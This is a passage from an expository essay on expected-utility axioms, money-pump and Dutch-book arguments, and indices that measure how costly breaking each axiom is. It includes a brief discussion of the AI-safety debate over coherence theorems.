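# Which Expected-Utility Axioms Can an Agent Break at Little Cost?

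## What do the expected-utility axioms require, and what is a money pump?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational agent ranks options whose results are uncertain. Decision theorists call such options prospects. A prospect is a probability distribution over final outcomes, and a final outcome is a description of the world that covers everything the agent cares about. A lottery ticket is a prospect, and so is a job offer. A sure prospect has just one possible outcome. On the theory, every outcome o has a utility u(o), which is a number, and a rational agent ranks prospects by their expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by probability:

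EU(X) = Σ p(o) · u(o), where p(o) is the probability of outcome o in prospect X.

Few people could put a number on their utility for anything, so defenders of expected-utility theory start from preferences alone. They show that an agent ranks prospects as if it were maximizing expected utility if its preferences satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. All four have critics. The best-known reply to the critics is that an agent that breaks an axiom can, in the right circumstances, end up paying for something it could have kept for free. This risk is much more serious for some axioms than for others.

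### The four axioms

X ≿ Y means that the agent ranks X at least as high as Y. The agent strictly prefers X to Y (X ≻ Y) when X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not, and is indifferent between them (X ∼ Y) when both hold. XpZ is a lottery that yields X with probability p and Z with probability 1 − p. Gustafsson (2022) uses the following versions of the axioms in *Money-Pump Arguments*.

| Axiom | Condition |
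| --- | --- |
| Completeness | X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X |
| Transitivity | If X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z |
| Independence | If X ≻ Y, then XpZ ≻ YpZ, for every p strictly between 0 and 1 |
| Continuity | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then XpZ ≻ Y ≻ XqZ, for some p and q strictly between 0 and 1 |

Completeness requires an agent to rank every pair of prospects, if only as equals. A student torn between careers in medicine and music may prefer neither without thinking them equally good. If she thought them equal, an extra $100 a year for doctors would make her prefer medicine, and it doesn't. Whether her lack of a ranking is a fault depends partly on what a preference is, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). If a preference is only a disposition to choose, completeness holds automatically, because she will have to do something. If it is a judgment that one option is better,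 she may have made no such judgment, and many philosophers hold that rationality doesn't require her to make one. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, require only that her missing rankings could be filled in without breaking any other requirement of rationality. As Gustafsson interprets completeness, an agent doesn't need to have already ranked all possible options, but only to be disposed to arrive at a ranking when a comparison comes up.

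In the stock example against transitivity, a coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but she can tell one from three and likes three better. If she cares only about taste, she is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, yet prefers three to one, which breaks transitivity. If she also wants to cut down on sugar, and so prefers the smaller amount whenever she can't taste a difference, then she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. Acyclicity is the requirement that strict preferences never form a circle like this. It is a weaker condition than transitivity, and people who break it are the easiest to exploit.

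Larry Temkin questions whether circular preferences are a mistake, arguing that the features that matter can change from one comparison to the next. For example, speed may decide between cars A and B, safety between B and C, and looks between A and C. John Broome answers that a fully described option can't become more or less desirable merely because of what it is compared with.

Independence requires an agent who prefers X to Y to also prefer a chance of X to the same chance of Y when the rest of the lottery is identical. Suppose someone prefers $1 million for sure to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. She also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because she now risks getting nothing either way and would rather try for the bigger prize. But the second pair gives a two-thirds chance of each option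 in the first pair and a one-third chance of nothing. No utilities fit both preferences. If the utility of $0 is zero, the first preference requires u($1M) > ½u($3M), while the second requires ⅓u($3M) > ⅔u($1M), which is equivalent to ½u($3M) > u($1M). Many people find both preferences reasonable, and Maurice Allais based a famous objection to the theory on a similar case. Her preferences even violate a weaker form of independence, on which X ≻ Y rules out YpZ ≻ XpZ but allows indifference between the two mixtures.

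Continuity rules out differences in value so large that no odds can compensate for them. Suppose a person prefers two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but would refuse any risk of death to get the second bar. With two bars as X, one bar as Y and death as Z, there is no p below 1 for which she prefers XpZ to Y, so she violates continuity. Her preferences seem sensible, but real violations may be rarer than people's statements suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people who claim they would never stake their lives against $10 will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries some small chance of death.

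### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does and does not establish

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern connected the axioms to the expected-utility formula. Their result concerns an agent's preferences over all the lotteries on a finite set of outcomes, including lotteries that have other lotteries as prizes. These preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for all lotteries X and Y, X ≿ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y). The function is unique up to positive linear transformation, meaning that if u fits, the functions that fit are exactly those of the form a·u + b, where a is positive and b is any number.

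The proof uses lotteries to measure utility. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a traveler prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok's utility is the chance of Cardiff in the lottery between those two that she finds exactly as good as Bangkok. If that chance is three-quarters, Bangkok has utility ¾. On a scale from 1 to 5, Bangkok would have utility 4, which represents the same preferences. Without completeness, there may be no lottery that she ranks equal to Bangkok. Without continuity, there may be none either, because every lottery between Amsterdam and Cardiff might be better than Bangkok, or every one might be worse.

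An agent that satisfies the axioms has the preferences it would have if it calculated expected utilities, but the theorem doesn't imply that anyone does or should calculate them. The zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, so utilities don't measure how good an outcome is in absolute terms and can't be compared between people. Two travelers can share every preference over these holidays and lotteries even if one would love to visit Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option. The theorem also takes the probabilities as given. Modeling a mountaineer who has to judge the weather for herself requires a richer theory, such as the one Leonard Savage published in 1954, in which the probabilities represent the agent's own beliefs.

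The theorem shows that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when they can be represented as maximizing expected utility. It gives no argument for satisfying the axioms, so an agent that is content not to maximize expected utility needs some further reason to conform to them.

### The professor with three contracts

The further reason goes back to a story in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955), which credits the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. Mr. S. can have one of three university jobs: full professor at $5,000 a year (A), associate professor at $5,500 (B) or assistant professor at $6,000 (C). He prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the prestige outweighs a small difference in salary. But he prefers C to A, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank. Mr. S. pays the department head $25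 to swap C for B, and another $25 to swap B for A. The department head then offers him C, the job he started with, which he prefers to A.

Gustafsson retells the story with a job candidate who can swap between three contracts by paying the dean a $20 bribe each time. The candidate starts with the full professorship, trades it for the assistant professorship, trades that for the associate professorship, and then trades back to the full professorship. He ends up with his original contract and $60 less, and the dean is ready to offer him the next swap.

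Davidson and colleagues treated the bribes as something of an afterthought. Their main complaint was that Mr. S. can't choose rationally at all, since whichever job he takes, he prefers another. The name "money pump" dates only from 1965, and the argument has become stricter since then. A modern money-pump argument describes a possible situation in which an otherwise rational agent knows every offer in advance and still, because of its preferences, pays for something it could have kept for free. The agent must know the offers because anyone can lose money to a swindler who knows more than they do, and that need not be a sign of irrationality. The argument is meant to show that the pattern of preferences is irrational, even though each single trade may be sensible for someone who has those preferences.

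Gustafsson argues that there are compelling money pumps against violations of completeness, transitivity and independence, and something just short of a money pump against violations of continuity. His argument for transitivity assumes completeness, the one for independence assumes both, and the one for continuity assumes the other three axioms. Doubt about completeness therefore casts doubt on all the other arguments, although the ban on cyclic preferences and the weaker form of independence can be defended without assuming completeness.

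### Fees, gaps and decision trees

Decision theorists call an option A− a souring of A if it is just like A except that it is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about. A sweetening, A+, is certainly better in one such respect. The souring is usually a small fee, but lost time or comfort would work equally well, and a fee isn't a souring for an agent that doesn't care about money. Money-pump arguments normally assume that if an agent strictly prefers A to B, some fee is small enough that A ≻ A− ≻ B.

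Sourings can also be used to distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. If the student were indifferent between medicine and music, cutting a doctor's pay by $100 would make her prefer music. It doesn't, and cutting a musician's pay by $100 doesn't make her prefer medicine either. She has a preferential gap between the two careers, written X ∥ Y, which means that neither is at least as preferred as the other, and a small souring or sweetening doesn't change that. Unlike indifference, a preferential gap violates completeness.

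A decision tree shows, in order, the choices an agent will or might face. Each choice point is called a node. Here is the dean's scheme as a tree, simplified so that only the last trade costs money.

```
Node 1: holding A. Trade it for C?
 ├─ no:  keep A
 └─ yes: Node 2: holding C. Trade it for B?
          ├─ no:  keep C
          └─ yes: Node 3: holding B. Pay a fee to get A back?
                   ├─ no:  keep B
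                   └─ yes: end with A−
```

The candidate prefers A to A−, A− to B, B to C, and C to both A and A−. These preferences don't change, and which option he ends up with depends on how he handles a series of choices.

A *myopic* chooser makes the choice at each node as if it were his only one. He prefers C to A, B to C, and A− to B, so he accepts all three trades and ends up paying to get back the contract he started with.

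A *naive* chooser starts on the plan that leads to the best final result, without asking whether he will stick to it. If his preferences are cyclic, no result is best, because each is worse than some other. Gustafsson considers a rule that excludes only A−, because A beats both A− and everything that A− beats. A naive chooser who follows this rule may set out for B. But once he holds B, he can no longer get A without the fee, so he compares the remaining options and pays the fee.

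A *sophisticated* chooser predicts his later choices and plans around them using backward induction, which starts at the end of the tree. At node 3 he would take A− over B. Accepting the trade at node 2 would therefore leave him with A−. He prefers C to A−, so he would keep C. The choice at node 1 is then between C and A, and he takes C. He makes one trade and pays nothing. Foresight protects him from this pump, but other pumps work even on agents who have it.

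A *resolute* chooser adopts a plan and keeps to it even at a node where he would otherwise deviate. If he plans to finish with B, he turns down A− at node 3 even though he prefers it to B, so he also avoids the fee. Whether choosing this way can be rational is disputed.

Much of that dispute concerns decision-tree separability, the principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on the parts of the tree the agent can still reach. Under this principle, it should not matter at node 3 that he once held A for free. Backward induction, as Gustafsson uses it, relies on separability. A resolute chooser violates it when he acts against his present preference to follow an earlier plan.

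The standard illustration of planning around one's own future choices is Homer's Ulysses, who wants to hear the sirens and then sail home. A naive Ulysses would approach their island unrestrained, intending to sail on, but would stay there for good. A sophisticated Ulysses foresees this and has his crew tie him to the mast. His case differs from the money pump because the sirens change what he wants. The candidate in the dean's office wants the same things at every node, so he can't blame his loss on a later self with different tastes.

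The last distinction is between forcing and non-forcing pumps. In a forcing pump, the agent's preferences require every losing step, as they do for a myopic candidate in the tree above. In a non-forcing pump, they allow these steps but don't require them. Suppose the student has a place in medicine, and someone offers to swap it for a place in music, and then to swap the place in music for medicine minus $100. She has a gap at both steps, so her preferences allow her to accept both offers and lose $100, but don't require it. She may well stop at music, having lost nothing. A non-forcing pump is therefore a much milder threat than the dean's for an agent that wants to avoid losing money.

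### Dutch books

A Dutch book is the counterpart of a money pump in probability theory. It is a set of bets on which one side loses whatever happens, and it exploits an agent's degrees of belief. Suppose a woman at the races is 30% confident that Ajax will win, 30% confident that Bella will, and only 50% confident that one or the other will. The probability axioms require the last figure to be 60%. If she regards bets at her own odds as fair, a bookmaker can sell her a $1 bet on Ajax and a $1 bet on Bella for 30 cents each, and buy from her a $1 bet on "Ajax or Bella" for 50 cents. She is then down 10 cents before the race begins. If either horse wins, she collects $1 and pays out $1, and if neither does, she collects and pays nothing, so she loses 10 cents in every case.

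The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows that if betting odds break the probability axioms, some set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss for one side. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that odds that obey the axioms never expose anyone to such a set, given suitable limits on the bets allowed.

Gustafsson counts Dutch-book arguments as money-pump arguments about credences, and both kinds of argument rest on the idea that a sure and avoidable loss reveals a defect. The bettor in a Dutch book has inconsistent beliefs, but her preferences are fine, since she only wants more money. Mr. S.'s defect is in his preferences. He could have flawless beliefs about everything and still hand over his $25, because nothing in the department head's offers depends on chance.

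## How should the cost of breaking an axiom be measured?

The department head can keep charging Mr. S. as long as Mr. S. has circular preferences. The student whose preferences have a gap between medicine and music may lose $100 or nothing. Both break an axiom, but calling them both "exploitable" leaves out how much each could lose and how likely the loss is.

### What makes one loss worse than another

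Breaking an axiom can lead to a certain loss or only to a chance of one. Gustafsson considers an agent that cares about money only in whole coins. It may prefer A to B so slightly that it wouldn't pay even the smallest coin to swap B for A, so a swindler can't charge it a fixed fee. But he can offer to swap B for a lottery that almost always yields A and occasionally yields A minus a coin. He will usually earn nothing from the swap, but he has no risk of losing money.

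It also matters whether the agent's preferences force the loss. If the student tosses a coin over each of the two swaps, she ends up $100 poorer one time in four, an average loss of $25, but her preferences don't fix those odds. An agent is *unexploitable* if no series of offers can force it into a sure loss, so this scheme doesn't make her exploitable. It is harder to be *opportunistic*, which also requires never accepting a sure loss, or forgoing a sure gain, when the agent's preferences leave it free to choose. Suppose someone offers to swap her place in medicine for one in music, and then the place in music for medicine plus $100. Her preferences allow her to refuse the first swap and so miss a free $100.

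An agent with cyclic preferences can lose money repeatedly, but the dean's scheme stops working once the losses change the candidate's preferences, for example if he becomes so poor that he cares more about salary than rank. Gustafsson also cites a 2016 review by Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig, which found that people don't let themselves be pumped continuously. Gustafsson doesn't count this against money-pump arguments, because someone who revises her preferences to stop the losses has accepted the arguments' conclusion.

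Protecting an agent from exploitation has drawbacks too. An agent that refuses every trade can't be swindled, but it misses all the good trades. An agent whose rule depends on which options it has turned down must remember them, and one that makes a binding commitment is less free to respond to news. Forming complete preferences also takes effort. In the discussion of the philosopher Elliott Thornley's essay *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), one commenter imagined an agent that would have to think a hundred times as long to close some of its preferential gaps. If it closed them arbitrarily to save time, its preferences might become intransitive, which could make it easier to exploit than before.

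The cost of breaking an axiom depends partly on how often the dangerous situation arises. This frequency doesn't affect Gustafsson's argument, because one of his premises is that a combination of preferences is irrational everywhere if it would force an agent to act irrationally in even one possible situation. But an agent that only wants to avoid losses has good reason to consider how likely it is to meet the dean. Another commenter on Thornley's essay asked who would pump a superintelligent machine, since most money pumps look contrived and unlikely to occur without an adversary.

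### Two indices

Economists have tried to measure these losses using records of what people buy. Suppose a shopper buys apples and nuts by the pound in two different weeks.

| Week | Price of apples, nuts | Pounds bought | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $1, $2 | 1 of apples, 4 of nuts | $9 | $6 |
| 2 | $2, $1 | 4 of apples, 1 of nuts | $9 | $6 |

In week 1 he could have had the second basket and $3 in change, but he chose the first. In week 2 he did the reverse. Economists treat each purchase as revealing a preference for the chosen basket over everything else he could have afforded, so his purchases reveal a cycle. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such cycles by requiring that if a chain of purchases reveals a preference for X over Y, then X never costs less than Y when the shopper buys Y. Afriat's theorem shows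 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, concave utility function that increases with the quantity of each good would lead the shopper to make them. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) sets out the theorem as a possible test for AI systems.

Afriat's cost-efficiency index measures how far purchases fall short of this. It counts a purchase as revealing a preference only over baskets that cost at most a fraction e of what the shopper spent, and the index is the largest e at which the violations disappear (strictly, the upper limit of such values). Here, the rejected basket always cost 6/9 of the chosen one, so the index is 2/3. An index of 1 indicates no waste, and *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) interprets a lower score as a sign that the shopper spends more than he needs to for the satisfaction he gets.

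Federico Echenique and colleagues proposed the money pump index in 2011. Imagine an arbitrageur who supplies the shopper at market prices. In week 1 she sells him his $9 basket and buys the other one for $6, and in week 2 she does the same with the baskets reversed. Her stock ends where it began, and she is $6 richer. The index, as Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, defines it, divides her profit over the cycle by what the shopper spent:

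[(9 − 6) + (9 − 6)] / (9 + 9) = 6/18 = 1/3

The one difference from the dean's scheme is that the shopper pays the arbitrageur exactly what he would have paid at the market and gets the baskets he wanted. He loses the $6 he could have saved by buying the same two baskets in the opposite order.

The two indices can give different results. Suppose the shopper buys three pounds of each good in week 2. This basket would have cost $9 in week 1, exactly what he spent that week, while the first basket would have cost him $3 less in week 2 than the one he bought. His choices violate GARP, and the money pump index is 3/18, or 1/6. But the cost-efficiency index is 1, because the cycle depends on a basket he could only just afford, and any e below 1 removes it. Andrews identifies this weakness, and also shows that the money pump index can jump after a tiny change in what someone buys. If the shopper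 takes 3.01 pounds of apples instead of 3, the second basket would have cost slightly more than he spent in week 1, so the violation vanishes and the index falls from 1/6 to zero.

Shopping records usually contain many cycles, so researchers take the mean or median of the cycles' scores. In Kader's example with three purchases, the cycles score 0.25, 0.125 and 0.2, for a mean of about 0.19. But 25 purchases can form over a trillion cycles of length ten, and no known method computes the exact mean quickly for large records, so Kader estimates it by sampling. For 396 households whose supermarket purchases violated GARP, the estimates came close to earlier ones based only on cycles of up to four purchases.

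Andrews applies the same approach to beliefs, measuring a Dutch book by its guaranteed profit per dollar staked. The woman at the races lost 10 cents on three $1 bets, so her score is about 3.3 cents per dollar.

### Pumpable money and wasted money

An arbitrageur's profit would be a poor measure of irrationality if it had little to do with how well the shopper serves his own ends. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, prove that the two are closely connected. Write p^t for the prices in week t and x^t for the basket the shopper buys. The arbitrageur buys the same baskets in a different order σ, and her best possible profit is

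TMP = max over σ of Σ p^t · (x^t − x^σ(t)).

This total money pump equals each of two measures of waste. The first is overspending, which is what the shopper spent minus the least he could have spent for the same total utility over all the weeks. The second is lost net utility, where a basket's net utility is its utility minus its price. This measure adds up how far each week's basket fell short of the best available basket in net utility. Nobody knows the shopper's true utility function, so both measures use whichever function makes him look least wasteful. For the shopper in the table, all three figures are $6.

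The first half of the proof shows that, whatever the shopper's utility function, his waste is at least as large as the arbitrageur's profit. Each week, he could have bought the basket that she bought, so his shortfall is at least the net utility of her basket minus that of his own. Over all the weeks, they buy the same baskets, so the utilities cancel and only the difference in cost remains, which is her profit. For the second half, Lanier and colleagues show that once she has found her best order, no further reordering would be profitable, so some utility function makes all her purchases optimal. Measured by that function, the shopper's waste is no larger than her profit.

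However, their standard is stricter than GARP. The shopper who bought 3.01 pounds of apples satisfies GARP, so some utility function explains his choices perfectly. The arbitrageur can still make $3.01 from him because he doesn't treat a dollar as equally valuable in both weeks. Someone on a fixed weekly budget might have good reason not to, so a positive total money pump doesn't necessarily mean that a shopper's preferences are inconsistent.

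Lanier and colleagues also show that the arbitrageur doesn't need to foresee individual purchases. If she knows only how often each price and each basket occurs, her long-run average profit is as high as if she could predict everything.

### Does every departure from expected utility cost something?

An agent that breaks the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms may still be safe from money pumps. For years, many writers on AI safety thought otherwise. Armstrong (2009), in *Money pumping*, wrote that people are vulnerable to money pumps only to the extent that they depart from the axioms, and concluded that alternative decision theories are "bad for your wealth". His conclusion doesn't follow, because his claim implies only that people who obey the axioms are safe.

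Thornley argues that no theorem closes this gap. He defines a coherence theorem as one showing that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless its preferences fit expected-utility maximization. A strategy is dominated if another is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. He reviews the results that people cite and finds that none meets his definition of a coherence theorem.

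| Result | What it shows | Why it falls short, according to Thornley |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Preferences fit expected-utility maximization if they obey certain axioms | They don't mention losses or dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent faces sure losses if its beliefs break the probability axioms or it updates them by a non-standard rule | They restrict beliefs, not preferences |
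| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It concerns neither preferences nor losses |
| Complete class theorem | A policy for acting on observations is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities that rule nothing out | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

Gustafsson's money-pump arguments connect the axioms to losses, but Thornley points out that they aren't theorems, because they rely on assumptions that an agent could reject. For example, an agent with incomplete preferences could avoid money pumps by taking into account which options it has already turned down. Gustafsson replied in the discussion that such a rule violates decision-tree separability, and that an option the agent can no longer have gives it no reason to choose differently now. Thornley answered that he was predicting what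 advanced artificial agents will do, and that they might follow the rule whether or not it is rationally required. Thornley's point is the relevant one for measuring cost, because if a workable rule prevents the loss, breaking the axiom does the agent little harm, even if a philosopher would call the rule irrational.

Other critics considered Thornley's definition too narrow. One said his title was like claiming that there are no voting impossibility theorems because someone can dispute the assumptions of Arrow's theorem. Thornley replied that the claim people had drawn from the theorems he discussed is false whatever those theorems are called.

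Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, try to show that coherence matters even without trades or swindlers. Their agent moves between states in a world without chance, and only the final state has value. Suppose the agent can reach any state from any other, but always stays where it is. Staying in a state is best only if no other state is more valuable, so this policy is optimal only if all states are equally valuable. More generally, they show which policies are optimal only in this trivial case.

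Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the theorem leaves out uncertainty and that, if earlier states could have value too, any policy would be optimal for some values. A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* called a conclusion of this kind close to vacuous. The theorem also assigns every final state a number, which amounts to assuming completeness. An agent that can't rank the states at all could stay where it is without giving up anything it prefers.

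The essay *Let's look for coherence theorems* presents a counterexample to the claim that only expected-utility maximizers avoid dominated strategies. A player can walk away with nothing or name a whole number. She loses if her number matches a secret one, and wins otherwise. Walking away isn't dominated, since any number she names might be the secret one. But no expected-utility maximizer would walk away, because there are infinitely many numbers and a maximizer must consider some of them extremely unlikely to be the secret one. If winning is worth W, losing is worth −L, and the number she names has probability p of being the secret one, her expected gain is (1 − p)W − pL, which is positive when p is small enough.

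A commenter objected that someone who refuses a bet this good still passes up a gain. The essay's author replied that calling the bet good assumes the player already has probabilities and utilities to judge it by, which is what the theorem was supposed to prove. The author adds that the claim holds for games decided by a single move, and leaves open whether it holds for longer games with a fixed maximum length.

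The economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden had reached a more general result in 2001. They formally defined invulnerability to money pumps, added a requirement of maximal opportunism, and proved that behavior can meet both while satisfying none of the standard consistency conditions. To get the usual theory back, they had to combine maximal opportunism with two further conditions. The three together imply choices that fit a single ranking of the options and obey the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, which is Savage's counterpart to independence, an agent comparing two gambles ignores any circumstances in which they have the same result.

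Gustafsson's argument also relies on more than the badness of sure losses, and his extra assumptions reintroduce the axioms. He assumes that if an agent with permissible preferences and beliefs makes an irrational series of choices, at least one of those choices must be irrational. He also assumes separability, which rules out rejecting a trade because of something the agent has already given up. Under these assumptions, every losing step in a successful money pump looks reasonable on its own, so the fault must lie in the preferences. If an agent may take the past into account, one of the steps can be the mistake, and its preferences may be permissible.

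### The infinite money pump

Critics have also argued that even agents who obey every axiom can be money-pumped. Suppose a woman prefers more money to less, and a swindler offers her one dollar after another, without end. She can stop at any point and keep what she has, but if she accepts every offer, she must return it all and pay a fee. Accepting the next dollar always looks better than stopping, but if she never stops, she ends up with less money than if she had refused every offer.

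Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne claimed in 2004 that an agent who can neither bind herself nor influence her later choices must accept every offer and lose. Gustafsson replies that rationality can't require her to accept every offer. If it did, she could predict at the first offer that she would accept all the rest, so accepting would lead to the fee and refusing would lead to no loss. She should then refuse, which contradicts the assumption. He also argues that rationality can't even permit her to accept them all. This argument uses a more cautious form of backward induction, which rules out a choice if some permissible way of continuing would leave her worse off than anything she might get by choosing otherwise.

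It remains unclear when she should stop. She can't always take the first exit, because the swindler could charge a small fee for it and a larger one for accepting everything. Gustafsson tentatively suggests that she leave at the first free exit. He argues that a plan to stop after a million dollars would be arbitrary, and that when she got there she would have no reason to stop.

She does forgo a sure gain, but so does anyone who stops at any point, since one more dollar is always available. Gustafsson concludes that money-pump arguments should treat only exploitability as a sign of irrationality, because if forgoing a sure gain also counted, even agents with flawless preferences would be irrational. But an agent who followed his advice would leave with nothing, when she would have gone home with a million dollars by picking an arbitrary stopping point and keeping to it.

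## Can an agent with cyclic preferences avoid paying?

The candidate in the dean's office prefers the full professorship to the associate professorship, the associate to the assistant, and the assistant to the full. These cyclic preferences cost him three $20 bribes. In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick replied that someone who sees such a series of bribes coming can stop paying.

Schick is right about the dean's original scheme, where backward induction protects the candidate. Wlodek Rabinowicz explains in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) that the first refusal ends the trading, so a candidate who plans ahead never ends up with something he likes less than A.

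### A dean who asks again

The candidate is safe only because a refusal lets him keep what he has. In 1997 Rabinowicz found a way to remove that safety. In his version, the dean makes exactly three offers and repeats any offer the candidate turns down, so the result depends only on how many times the candidate trades.

| Trades | Final contract | Total paid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Full professor | $0 |
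| 1 | Assistant professor | $20 |
| 2 | Associate professor | $40 |
| 3 | Full professor | $60 |

If the bribes are too small to change his preferences, he prefers each row of the table to the one above it. He will accept the third offer whatever he did before, because no offers follow it. He knows this at the second offer, so he accepts that too, because refusing would only leave him one row higher. The same reasoning applies to the first offer. He makes all three trades even though he foresees the $60 loss, because refusing once would leave him an associate professor who has paid $40, which he likes even less. Rabinowicz proves that this argument works for cycles of any length and any number of rounds.

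The proof's weak point is that the candidate must predict what he would do after every possible answer to the first offer, including an irrational one, and he may not trust himself to choose well after making a mistake. Gustafsson describes an agent who expects that accepting the first trade would lead to further blunders and leave him with C, while refusing it would lead to B. He prefers B, so he refuses. His expectations are consistent, because he predicts blunders only after a choice that is itself a mistake. Rabinowicz suggests that a confident agent would dismiss a slip or two as isolated. Tom Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014), answers that a single slip may make a less confident agent doubt himself.

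Dougherty's own pump doesn't require the victim to predict anything. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. She has a pint of each. A seller offers to swap her vanilla for strawberry, for a small fee that she chooses. He will also swap a pint of strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. The table shows what she ends up with.

| Other swaps she accepts | If she accepts the first swap | If she refuses it |
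| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 1 chocolate, minus the fee | 2 vanilla, 1 chocolate |
| Strawberry for chocolate only | 1 strawberry, 2 chocolate, minus the fee | 1 vanilla, 2 chocolate |
| Chocolate for vanilla only | 1 vanilla, 2 strawberry, minus the fee | 2 vanilla, 1 strawberry |
| Neither | 2 strawberry, 1 chocolate, minus the fee | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 1 chocolate |

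In every row, if she accepts, she trades a pint of vanilla and the fee for a pint of strawberry, and she prefers the strawberry. She accepts the other two swaps for the same reason, and ends up with the ice cream she started with, but without the fee.

This pump covers fewer cases than Rabinowicz's. The goods must come in units, so it doesn't work on a candidate who can hold only one job. Jones's tastes must also stay the same however much ice cream she has, and Dougherty admits that the pump doesn't work on someone whose preferences become transitive once she owns two pints. Finally, her choices must not influence each other. If refusing the first swap would cause her to refuse the other two, and accepting it would cause her to accept them, she should compare the top left of the table with the bottom right, in which case she refuses and loses nothing.

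### Paying the dean to stop

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) avoids both sets of problems by having the exploiter ask for the money first. In its Upfront Money Pump, the exploiter makes another offer only if the agent refuses the current one.

```
Node 1: holding A. Pay a fee to end the offers?
 ├─ yes: end with A−
 └─ no:  Node 2: holding A. Trade it for B?
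          ├─ yes: end with B
          └─ no:  Node 3: holding A. Trade it for C?
                   ├─ yes: end with C
                   └─ no:  keep A
```

At node 3 the candidate would take C, which he prefers to A. So at node 2 he is choosing between B and C, and he would take B. That makes node 1 a choice between A− and B. He prefers A−, so he pays the dean to keep a contract that was already his.

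The agent doesn't need to trust himself to choose rationally after a mistake. Suppose that refusing at both node 1 and node 2 were rational. He would then reach node 3 without having made a mistake, and he would take C. But if he could foresee this at node 2, turning down B would be a mistake, because he prefers B to C. So if refusing at node 1 is rational, he takes B at node 2. Refusing at node 1 then means giving up A− for B, and he prefers A−, so that refusal can't be rational either.

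### Can he reject a premise?

Gustafsson lists the assumptions behind this argument. In plain terms, they are:

- The candidate reasons backward from the last offer, at least while he has made no mistakes.
- Only the options he can still reach affect what it is rational for him to choose (decision-tree separability).
- Someone could actually put him through this series of offers.
- Some fee is small enough that he would pay it to have A rather than B.
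- It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free.
- If a set of preferences forces an agent to be irrational in one possible situation, that set is irrational in every situation.

The first four explain why the agent pays. The last two are needed only to call its preferences irrational, so an agent that cares only about its losses can ignore them.

Arif Ahmed has proposed an alternative to backward induction called self-regulation. Where possible, the candidate avoids any choice that could lead to a result he wouldn't pick from the full list of results. He would never pick A− from a list that includes A, so he refuses to pay at node 1. This saves him the fee, but if he then follows his preferences, he takes B at node 2, which he likes less than A−.

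Gustafsson also constructs a pump that works on self-regulating agents. Suppose a lottery will give the candidate one of the three contracts, each with a one-in-three chance. The dean offers to leave him alone for $20. If he refuses, the dean will wait until after the lottery and then charge $40 to swap the contract he won for the one he prefers to it. The candidate knows he would accept the swap whichever contract he won, so refusing to pay now gives him an equal chance of each contract minus $40, while paying gives him an equal chance of each minus $20. He therefore pays the $20, although the original lottery was free. Self-regulation can't help, because both choices leave him with something he would have rejected in favor of that lottery.

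The candidate might instead deny that only the remaining options matter. If he hates being swindled, he could prefer A− to B in general, but prefer B to A− when he could have kept A for free. He would then refuse at node 1. Gustafsson objects that if any difference in history can create a new outcome, no series of choices could reveal a cycle. He counts two outcomes as different only if rationality doesn't require indifference between them, and he argues that it does here. But a candidate who hates being swindled keeps his money whether or not the dislike is rational. The candidate could also keep his money by adopting a plan, if he can stick to it.

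Some apparent cycles make the series of offers impossible. John Broome's character Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, and staying at home to visiting Rome. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home when he could go mountaineering would be cowardly. Maurice has no real cycle, since staying at home as a coward and staying at home without cowardice are different outcomes. He would have one only if he also preferred mountaineering to staying at home without cowardice. *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy 2014) follows Broome in pointing out that redescribing outcomes this way can't explain away every cycle, because the ban on cycles would then rule out nothing.

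### Intransitive preferences without a cycle

The coffee drinker who cares only about taste is harder to exploit than the candidate. If A is three lumps of sugar, B is one and C is two, her preferences are A ≻ B ∼ C ∼ A. Suppose she starts with three lumps and faces the Upfront Money Pump. At node 3, she might end up with A or C. She prefers A to B and is indifferent between C and B, so she turns down B at node 2. She therefore has no reason to pay at node 1.

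To exploit her, a swindler can use small fees to break her indifference. Suppose she would pay two cents to have three lumps rather than one, and always takes the cheaper of two cups that taste the same. She then has these preferences:

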